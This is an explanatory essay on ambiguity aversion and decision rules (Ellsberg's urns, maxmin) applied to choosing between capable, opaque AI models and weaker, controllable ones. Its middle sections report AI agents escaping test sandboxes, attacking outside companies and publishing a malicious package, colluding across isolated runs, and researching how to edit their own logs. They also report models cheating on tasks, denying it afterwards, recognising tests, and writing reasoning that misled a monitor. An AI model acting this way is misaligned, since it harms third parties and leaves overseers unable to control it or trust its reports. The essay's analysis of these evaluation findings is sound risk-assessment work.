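# Ambiguity aversion in the choice between capable, opaque AI models and weaker, controllable ones

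## The choice between a capable model and a well-understood one

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones, beyond what the average estimate of the unknown odds would justify. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly through small bets on coloured balls. It may also influence how a hospital, a bank or a software company chooses an AI model. Often the choice is between a capable model and a weaker one. The capable model does more of the work, or does it better, but nobody has a good estimate of how often it fails badly. The weaker model does less, but it has a long record and a failure rate the organisation can look up.

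An organisation can choose the weaker model without being averse to ambiguity. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical account of when firms replace people with AI, includes not only performance and direct cost but also the probability of a failure, the size of the loss, how visible the error is, and how far the organisation has to answer for it. Any of these last four can count against the capable model even when the firm knows every probability involved. The account treats the risks as inputs, so it does not cover firms that cannot reliably estimate them.

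*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the choice at issue here. It models a firm choosing between a legacy AI system and a frontier one. If the firm's governance lags behind the system's capability, the frontier system exposes the firm to more potential damage, which can make keeping the legacy system the better choice. This result, which the paper calls the "sandboxing trap", is for a single firm without competitive pressure. The firm chooses the option with the higher value, as any careful buyer would. Ambiguity aversion goes beyond this comparison, and identifying it requires separating several ideas that people tend to conflate when they call AI "risky" or "black-box".

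### Risk, ambiguity, opacity and control

The best-known distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. People facing a risk know how outcomes are spread across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fires in buildings. Under uncertainty, the situation is too close to unique to belong to such a group. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory, who can estimate how the investment will turn out, and even judge how far to trust the estimate, but has too few similar cases to measure the odds. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, with every gradation between the life-insurance table and the one-off business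 decision.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) said that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He observed that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had calculated the odds. Contrary to a standard view in economics, Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that this kind of uncertainty is real, and he thinks that it may bear on artificial intelligence.

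*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) points out that Knight meant that *objective* probabilities were missing, and that he expected people to form personal ones regardless. Later writers often attribute a stronger claim to him. Knight discussed a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If the man had to bet, he "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal", and so would treat a bet on the urn the same as a bet on a fair coin.

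Risk now means uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known, and ambiguity means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A model known to fail in 3% of uses carries risk, and one whose failure rate could be 1% or 12%, with no way to tell which, also carries ambiguity. More evidence can reduce ambiguity without changing the estimate. For example, after another thousand trials the best estimate may still be 3%, but with a much narrower range of plausible rates.

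A model is opaque when nobody has a usable account of how it reaches its outputs, but its failure rate can still be known. Fire insurers have long worked with a similar lack of explanation. Knight noted that no insurer can say what the "real" chance is that a particular building will burn on a particular day. The causes at work in any one building are mostly hidden, yet the records for a whole class of buildings give a rate good enough to set a premium. Similarly, suppose a neural network has sorted ten million parcels on one conveyor line, and staff have logged every parcel that went astray. The firm knows the network's error rate very closely, even though nobody can explain any of its decisions. That rate remains reliable as long as the parcels and the line stay much the same, but the firm must judge whether they will, since the log only covers past parcels.

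People can also see how a mechanism works without knowing its odds. Oechssler and Roomets (2014) built such a device for *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*. Students hammered nails wherever they liked within marked areas of a plywood board, which then became the back wall of a tall box. At the end of the session, a student would drop rubber balls in at the top, and the balls would bounce off the nails into white or black bags. The number of balls in each colour of bag would determine how many yellow and how many blue marbles went into an urn. Every working part was visible, but neither the students nor the experimenters had any idea how the balls would divide. Similarly, a bank clerk may be able to read every line of a simple ten-rule loan-screening program and still not know how often it would turn away good borrowers in a town where nobody has run it.

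Controllability, finally, is the degree to which an organisation can limit what a model does, stop it, or undo the result. It mainly reduces the size of losses. For example, a payment limit on an AI purchasing agent caps the cost of each mistake, but the organisation still does not know how often the agent will make mistakes. Other controls prevent some failures altogether, but the lower failure rate can be just as ambiguous.

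In practice, these properties tend to occur together. The weaker model usually has the longer record and is easier to control, so it is hard to tell from the choice alone what the organisation was avoiding. A board that says it turned down a model "because it is a black box" may have been worried about explaining decisions to customers (opacity), being unable to halt a bad run (control), or not knowing the failure rate (ambiguity). An explanation tool would address the worry about opacity but might not help the board estimate the failure rate.

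### Ellsberg's urns

The evidence that people respond to ambiguity itself starts with Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The paper described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow the standard theory of rational choice nor want to.

One example uses two urns. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if it is that colour. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the known urn. No single probability *p* of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with these preferences, because preferring the known urn for a bet on red means that *p* is below one half, while preferring it for a bet on black means that 1 − *p* is below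 one half, so *p* is above one half.

The more famous version uses only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The person chooses first between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
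| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People usually choose A and D, the two bets with known odds. If *r*, *b* and *y* are a person's probabilities for the three colours, choosing A over B implies *r* > *b*. Choosing D over C implies *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*. Again, no set of probabilities fits both choices. These choices also break the sure-thing principle, the axiom that a preference between two options should not depend on events in which they give the same result (here, drawing a yellow ball).

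Dislike of risk cannot explain these choices. Every bet in the table pays either $100 or nothing, so the better bet is the one with the better chance of winning, however much a person values the money. Most people like Bet A even though it leaves them with nothing two times out of three.

Pessimism about the urn does not explain choosing A and D either. Someone who suspects that there are few black balls has a good reason to take A, but should then also take C, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. People who choose A and D act as though black were scarce when they are offered a bet on black, and as though yellow were scarce when they are offered a bet that needs yellow. Ellsberg described them as acting, "without actually expecting the worst", as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates suggest. Ambiguity aversion therefore differs from a high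 estimate of danger, because an ambiguity-averse person may not believe that the bad outcome is likely.

Ellsberg offered these as thought experiments and tried them on the leading theorists of the day. By his account, which Machina and Siniscalchi reproduce, Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, Jacob Marschak violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Leonard Savage, who wrote the axioms, also violated them when Ellsberg tested him. A minority of people prefer the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them just as reasonable as the rest.

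Later laboratory experiments have confirmed the pattern, though less strongly than its fame suggests. Oechssler and Roomets collected 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns and found that an average of 56.6% of subjects were classed as ambiguity averse, with a range of 8% to 93% across studies. The average was 51.2% in studies that checked for a strict preference, for instance by offering a larger prize on the ambiguous bet. Subjects in such experiments might suspect the experimenter of rigging the urn, which is a long-standing worry. The nail board was meant to remove that suspicion, since no experimenter could have known how the balls would fall. With the board, about 40% of subjects still avoided the ambiguous colour and about a quarter chose it. The share avoiding it was roughly the same when the experimenters could have fixed the mix, so distrust of whoever filled the urn is probably not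 the main cause of ambiguity aversion.

Machina and Siniscalchi list experiments on business owners, actuaries and executives with the same overall findings as those on students. They also describe how MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls in the one-urn problem from 20% to 50%. The contradictory pair of choices was most common at 33%, where the known and unknown bets are about equally good on average. This matters for AI because an organisation choosing between models is seldom comparing two options of equal average value, and it may have to give up a lot to choose the weaker one.

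The urn experiments differ from the AI case in a second way, because they offer a fair chance of a prize, while a serious AI failure is an unlikely loss. Experiments disagree about how people respond to ambiguity in unlikely losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used movements in stock indices as the source of uncertainty. They found a preference for ambiguity in unlikely gains, but aversion to it in likely gains and unlikely losses, which would include the AI case. An older study by Kahn and Sarin, reported by Machina and Siniscalchi, also found aversion to ambiguity when there was a small chance of loss. However, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains, but mostly neutrality or a preference for ambiguity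 when they introduced losses or lower likelihoods. It would therefore be rash to assume that every organisation will instinctively avoid a small, poorly measured chance of disaster. These experiments also tested individuals, whereas a company's decision passes through committees and lawyers.

### A worked example

The standard theory that the urns challenge is expected utility. To evaluate an option, list its possible outcomes, give each a number *u* for how good it is, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up:

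EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

The rule is to choose the option with the highest total, using personal probabilities where no objective ones exist. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms will choose as if following this rule with a single set of personal probabilities. No such set is consistent with choosing both A and D.

In this example, whose numbers are invented, an organisation chooses between a weaker model and a capable one. It measures value in units per year and values every unit equally, so *u*(*x*) = *x*. Each model has at most one serious failure a year, which loses the organisation 1,000 units. The weaker model produces 40 units a year and has a 1% chance of failing. The capable model produces 100, and there are two hypotheses about its chance of failing in a given year: 1% on the benign hypothesis and 12% on the bad one.

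| Option | Yearly benefit | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 | 1% | 10 | 30 |
| Capable model, benign hypothesis | 100 | 1% | 10 | 90 |
| Capable model, bad hypothesis | 100 | 12% | 120 | −20 |

The ambiguity matters because which model is better depends on which hypothesis is true. If the bad hypothesis put the failure rate at 6%, the capable model would still be worth 40, more than the controllable model's 30, and the organisation could choose it without determining which hypothesis was true. The two models are worth the same when 100 − 1,000*p* = 30, which gives a break-even failure rate of *p* = 7%.

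Suppose that after looking at the evidence the organisation gives the benign hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the bad one 0.2. Probabilities of this sort, attached to rival hypotheses about a failure rate, are called second-order weights. The capable model is then worth

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−20) = 72 − 4 = 68,

more than twice the value of the weaker model. An ambiguity-neutral organisation, one that cares only about the average, takes the capable model. It would change its mind only if it came to think the bad hypothesis more likely than not. With weight *q* on the bad hypothesis the capable model is worth 90 − 110*q*, and this falls to 30 at *q* = 60/110, or about 0.545.

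Averaging the failure rates first gives the same answer: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%, and 100 − 32 = 68. A neutral organisation uses only this average, so it would be indifferent between the capable model and a third model with the same benefit of 100 and a failure rate that years of records have established as 3.2%. An ambiguity-averse organisation would prefer the third model, and would accept a slightly smaller benefit to have it.

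This comparison can distinguish the motives. An organisation that estimates the danger to be high, with *q* above 0.545, rejects the capable model but does not object to the measured one, and evidence for the benign hypothesis would change its mind. A risk-averse organisation dislikes large losses even at known odds. If it counts every unit of net loss as *k* units and every unit of gain as one, it values the weaker model at 39.6 − 9.6*k* and the capable model at 96.8 − 28.8*k*, so it switches to the weaker model once *k* reaches about 3. But it marks down the measured model by exactly as much as the capable one, because the failure rate is 3.2% in both cases and the calculation does not depend on the source of that figure.

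Better control could also limit the damage from the capable model's failures. If each failure caused a loss of less than about 583 instead of 1,000, the model would be worth more than 30 even on the bad hypothesis, and this would require no new information about how often the model fails.

The remaining case is an organisation that accepts every figure in the table, assigns a probability of 0.2 to the bad hypothesis and would buy the measured model at 68, but still chooses the weaker model at 30. It is discounting the capable model by at least 38 units a year for ambiguity alone.

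## Why a capable model's risks are hard to measure

In the worked example, the capable model had two possible failure rates, 1% and 12% a year. An organisation may be unable to tell which is right, partly because a clean test record proves little. If testers run a new model through 300 trials and see no serious failure, the observed failure rate is zero. But a model that fails once in every 500 uses on average would also get through 300 trials without a failure more than half the time.

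### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the true failure rate, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

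because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. More confidence costs more trials: for 99% the 3 becomes 4.6, so a ceiling of 1% takes about 460 clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces such bounds back to 1934 and notes that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials.

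The warning against treating zero observed failures as zero risk is also old. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic statement to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Standard software can still obscure the problem. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) explains that when every observation is zero, two common ways of computing error bars give an interval from zero to zero, which excludes any true rate above zero.

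The bound is an upper limit and doesn't show how far below it the true failure rate lies. A model that has passed 300 trials might fail once in 150 uses or once in a million. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

In the worked example, the capable model is the better choice if its chance of a serious failure in a year is below 7%. Ruling out a higher chance would take 42 years without a serious failure. Nobody will wait that long, so testers run individual tasks instead. If the model handles 10,000 tasks a year, a 7% yearly chance is equivalent to about one serious failure in 138,000 tasks. To rule out a higher rate than that, testers need roughly 413,000 trials without a serious failure.

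Those trials also have to be independent. If testers write 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, and a model that passes one version of a template tends to pass them all, the 3,000 results may provide little more information than 30 would. Failures can also spread from one run to another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Counting this as either 700 failures in 1,200 trials or a single failure would be misleading. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a failure rate measured on single agents would not have covered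 this case.

### Right once and right every time

Many test scores record a single attempt at each question, which can make a small error rate look harmless. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

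The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants, and the highest score on that measure was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in four tries and the rate of succeeding in all four ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

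Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The rates also overstate how often an ordinary user would see errors, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong. Even so, a firm that chains many such steps without checking each one should care much more about the rate for four answers in a row than the rate for single answers.

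Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. A company that gives a model scanned forms therefore faces a different error rate from a company that gives it typed forms, even if both bought the model based on the same published score.

### When use differs from the tests

Anthropic ran into a much more serious version of this problem in 2026. On July 30, its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case from January.

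All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is normal in such tests.

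In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email provider, opened an account on PyPI (the public repository for most Python software), and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

The first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which TechSpot reports involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If that rate were fixed, 3,000 test runs would have had only a 12% chance of including even one such run. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found the four incidents already known, which by then covered seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

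Anthropic then recreated the situation with a simulated internet and a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. So the rate of this sort of behaviour is one in 69 million, one in 23,500 or four in five, depending on which situations are counted. An organisation needs the rate for its own mix of situations, which none of these figures gives. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions behind the 82% arise in ordinary use. It also says the 82% is probably too high, because the program running the test was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

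Pre-release audits had given no warning. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. More trials of the existing tests would have lowered the 3/*n* ceiling for those tests, but they would not have tested the model in this kind of exercise.

The audits were also too noisy to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should release. One had been trained with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

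In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also described unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was one of the models involved and that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, which makes this case harder to dismiss than the incidents caused by a misconfigured test.

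### Models that recognise a test

A clean test record is evidence against the bad hypothesis only if a bad model would be more likely than a good one to fail the test. In the worked example, the bad hypothesis has a weight of 0.2. If testers faithfully simulated 20 years of use and saw no failures, that weight would fall to about 0.02. But if a bad model can tell when it is being tested, and then fails no more often than a good one, the weight stays at 0.2 no matter how many years testers simulate without a failure.

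Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it, which would make them harder to audit as they become more capable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review of cheating by AI agents, cites an Anthropic report from March on test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

The 2026 incidents suggest that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the recreated exercise, the model believed that the situation was fake in some way in every run where it took a severely harmful action. In 76% of these runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. The exercise was in fact a simulation. A test may therefore understate a model's danger, or overstate it if the model acts harmfully partly because it thinks the situation is fake.

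Models can do harm even when they have evidence that their environment is real. During the original incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic also replayed Mythos 5's transcript with increasingly strong hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

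Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible, because many training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. Whatever the cause, testers do not know whether to adjust a test score up or down, or by how much, to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

Opacity makes this problem worse. An organisation that understood why a model behaves well in tests could judge whether it will continue to do so elsewhere. Researchers can look for an explanation mainly in the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes for itself before it acts, and in its internal activity, which interpretability research studies.

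Anthropic's changing explanation of the incidents shows how a reasoning trace can mislead. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their traces. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, since they had explained away much of the evidence that the internet was real. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

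The reasoning trace also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, another Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it took the talk of simulation to mean that the activity was permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Traces are still useful, because models often state what they are doing. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four developers on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring code. The trace included an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which a model cheated, so a reader looking for one would not have found it in the other 28%.

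Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Even the logs may need checking, because METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

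Interpretability has not yet solved this measurement problem. Anthropic's analyses of internal activity "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. The company says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how to interpret the evidence. An organisation with access only to the finished model is unlikely to reach firmer conclusions.

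### Is the weaker model safer?

The weaker model has the advantage of a known record, but the evidence on cheating does not support the common assumption that less capable models are generally less dangerous. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents using 20 different models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

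*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, cheated most, in 62.8% of runs. xAI's Grok 4.7 was next at 50.9%, and four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. A buyer who chose a small, cheap model out of caution could have picked the one that cheated most.

The gaps between the highest and lowest scores are far too large to be noise, but finer comparisons are unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

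Anthropic's recreated incidents also had mixed results. The table shows how often each Claude model took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise, and how often it tried to break out of its sandbox, a sealed-off environment, during ordinary coding work.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
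| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried to escape, while Sonnet 4.6, from a smaller line, tried in 70% of runs. But Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of severe harm, and Mythos 5, one of the strongest models, had by far the highest. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models. Differences in training seem to explain more of these results than differences in ability do. Anthropic suspects that models learn to push past boundaries in flawed training environments that reward cheating, and it has been repairing those environments.

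Some evidence also supports the old assumption, because some failures take skill. NIST, the US standards agency, searched agents' transcripts on 40 cybersecurity challenges for cases where the agent had found the solution online. It found three for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3, and none for nine other models, including the weaker GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, since there were only four cases and the number of attempts varied between models.

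A better argument for the weaker model is that its failures would probably be less severe. A less able system with the same tendencies as Mythos 5 would probably have got stuck somewhere between the email address and the vendor's database. The worked example sets the loss from a failure at 1,000 units for both models, which may understate the loss from the capable one.

Capable models are also given harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman interprets this to mean that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, good behaviour on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on the difficult tasks an organisation buys it to do.

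### When the known record stops applying

The weaker model's 1% rate also applies only to particular situations, and organisations seldom keep those fixed. Staff try the model on new tasks, the supplier updates it, and attackers learn how it behaves. Rates can depend heavily on the environment. In Thaman's results, closing simple loopholes in the test environment cut the same models' cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Cheating could rise if a firm moves a well-behaved model from a tightly built system to one with more loopholes.

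An old record may also be clean only because nobody has looked for problems. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 with an early version of Opus 4.6. It came to light only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. A bank that has used the same model for three years might have a similar gap in its log, particularly for errors that customers do not notice or report.

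In the worked example, the weaker model is worth 40 − 1,000*p*, where *p* is its failure rate, so a rise in that rate from 1% to 4% would reduce its value from 30 to zero. An organisation that expects to change how it uses the weaker model should therefore also estimate a range of failure rates for it. This range will usually be narrower than the capable model's, because part of the weaker model's record will still apply.

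The capable model's benefit of 100 units is also an estimate, and cheating can inflate it. An agent that looks up the answer to a test gets credit for a skill it may not have. NIST gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix old bugs in real software. Later versions of that software already contain the fixes, so an agent that can access the newer code could copy them.

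Inconsistency also lowers the capable model's benefit because people have to check its work. If checking and disappointment cut that benefit from 100 to 62, the model's average value would fall from 68 to 30, the same as the weaker model's. Even an organisation with no aversion to ambiguity would then have no reason to prefer the capable model.

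## Maxmin: judging each model by its worst plausible case

An organisation that cannot settle on one failure rate for the capable model may still know which rates it cannot rule out. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gives a rule for choosing on that basis. A prior is the probability a person gives to an event before seeing further evidence, and in the standard theory everyone has exactly one for each event. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn has too little information to form a single prior. The person instead considers a set of priors and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it.

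In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

V(*f*) = the minimum of EU*ₚ*(*f*) over every *p* in *C*,

where *C* is the set of plausible probabilities and EU*ₚ*(*f*) is the expected utility of *f* calculated with the probabilities *p*. The rule, maxmin expected utility, is to choose the option with the highest V. If *C* contains only one *p*, this is ordinary expected utility.

The maxmin rule accounts for Ellsberg's one-urn choices. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for Bet A (red) and zero for Bet B (black), so a maxmin chooser takes A. It is 1/3 for Bet C (red or yellow) and 2/3 for Bet D (black or yellow), so the same chooser takes D. Most people also choose A and D. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, accept that the rule fits these choices but deny that the choices are rational.

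The worst mix for Bet B has no black balls, and the worst mix for Bet C has as many as possible. No single probability can match both mixes, but maxmin doesn't need one because it judges each bet by its own worst mix. The set of probabilities can also be much narrower than the full range from 0 to 2/3. Someone who is sure that between 30% and 37% of the balls are black still takes A over B (33% against a lowest chance of 30%) and D over C (67% against a lowest chance of 63%).

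### The two axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler also identified the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the rule to describe them. Four of their six axioms are common in decision theory, such as the axiom that an option at least as good as another in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The other two replace the standard independence axiom. Under that axiom, a person who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a coin toss between *f* and *h* to a coin toss between *g* and *h*, for any third option *h*.

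Certainty independence keeps this requirement only when *h* gives the same result in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought people could picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than a mixture with another gamble, and so would be less likely to reverse their preference. If value is proportional to money, as in the worked example, the axiom means that multiplying all the payoffs of two options by the same positive number, or adding the same sum to all of them, doesn't change how the options rank. A firm that prefers the weaker model should still prefer it after a tax takes a tenth of the value of each model, or after both suppliers add a fee of five units.

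Uncertainty aversion requires that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose someone thinks that red balls make up between 40% and 60% of Ellsberg's unknown urn. A $100 bet on either colour then has a lowest expected value of $40. If the person tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, the chance of winning is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½ whatever the share *p* of red balls, so the mixture is worth $50. Standard independence would make the mixture worth the same as either bet alone, so hedging would have no value. Certainty independence is compatible with a preference for hedging because a sure payment can't hedge anything.

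The proof turns the two axioms into arithmetic. Let *I*(*f*) be the sure payoff that a person considers exactly as good as *f*. Certainty independence gives

*I*(*af* + *c*) = *aI*(*f*) + *c*

for any positive number *a* and any constant *c*. Adding uncertainty aversion gives

*I*(*f* + *g*) ≥ *I*(*f*) + *I*(*g*).

In the urn example, the two bets are worth $40 each, but together they are certain to pay $100, which is more than the sum of their separate values. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that any valuation that has these properties and never falls when payoffs rise is the minimum expected value over some set *C* of probability distributions, and that the person's preferences determine *C* uniquely.

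On this reading, the set comes from the person's choices, so it can reflect temperament as well as evidence. Two managers might read the same test report and act on different sets because one is more timid. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention another reading, in which *C* contains the probability distributions that a statistical problem leaves open. Their axioms then support a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. The second reading suits an organisation better because its staff can at least argue about which failure rates the evidence excludes.

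### The worked example under maxmin

The capable model is worth 90 under the benign hypothesis and −20 under the bad one. If the organisation considers both plausible, the capable model's value under maxmin is −20. The weaker model is worth 30 under either hypothesis, so the organisation chooses it.

Maxmin does not use the weight of 0.2 on the bad hypothesis. Even if the organisation gave that hypothesis one chance in a thousand, so that the capable model was worth 89.89 on average, it would still choose the weaker model under maxmin. It would accept the capable model only if that model's yearly benefit rose from 100 to more than 150, or if its highest plausible failure rate fell below 7%. A test therefore has value under this rule only if it might lower the highest plausible failure rate.

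An organisation may instead be unsure of the probability *q* of the bad hypothesis, and believe only that *q* lies in some interval. The capable model is worth 90 − 110*q*, which is lowest at the upper end of the interval.

| Plausible weights on the bad hypothesis | Lowest value of the capable model | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 exactly | 68 | Capable |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 46 | Capable |
| 0 to 0.5 | 35 | Capable |
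| 0.1 to 0.6 | 24 | Weaker |
| 0 to 1 | −20 | Weaker |

Maxmin rejects the capable model only when the upper end of the range passes the break-even weight of about 0.545, wherever the lower end is. An organisation with a best estimate of 0.2 and a range up to 0.5 can therefore be quite averse to ambiguity and still buy the capable model, while someone who has the same best estimate but will not rule out 0.6 rejects it.

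Maxmin values each option using the probability in the set that is least favorable to it, so the decision depends mostly on which probabilities the set includes. A risk officer who wants to stop a purchase has to persuade others only that a failure rate above 7% is plausible, not that the model is probably dangerous.

Maxmin can also favour the capable model. If the tasks change, the organisation might be unable to rule out a 7% failure rate for the weaker model. Its lowest value would then be 40 − 70 = −30, below the capable model's −20. The two lowest values are equal when the weaker model's highest plausible failure rate is 6%. An organisation that applies the rule to the capable model but trusts the weaker model's past record is not following maxmin.

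### Hurwicz: mixing the worst and the best

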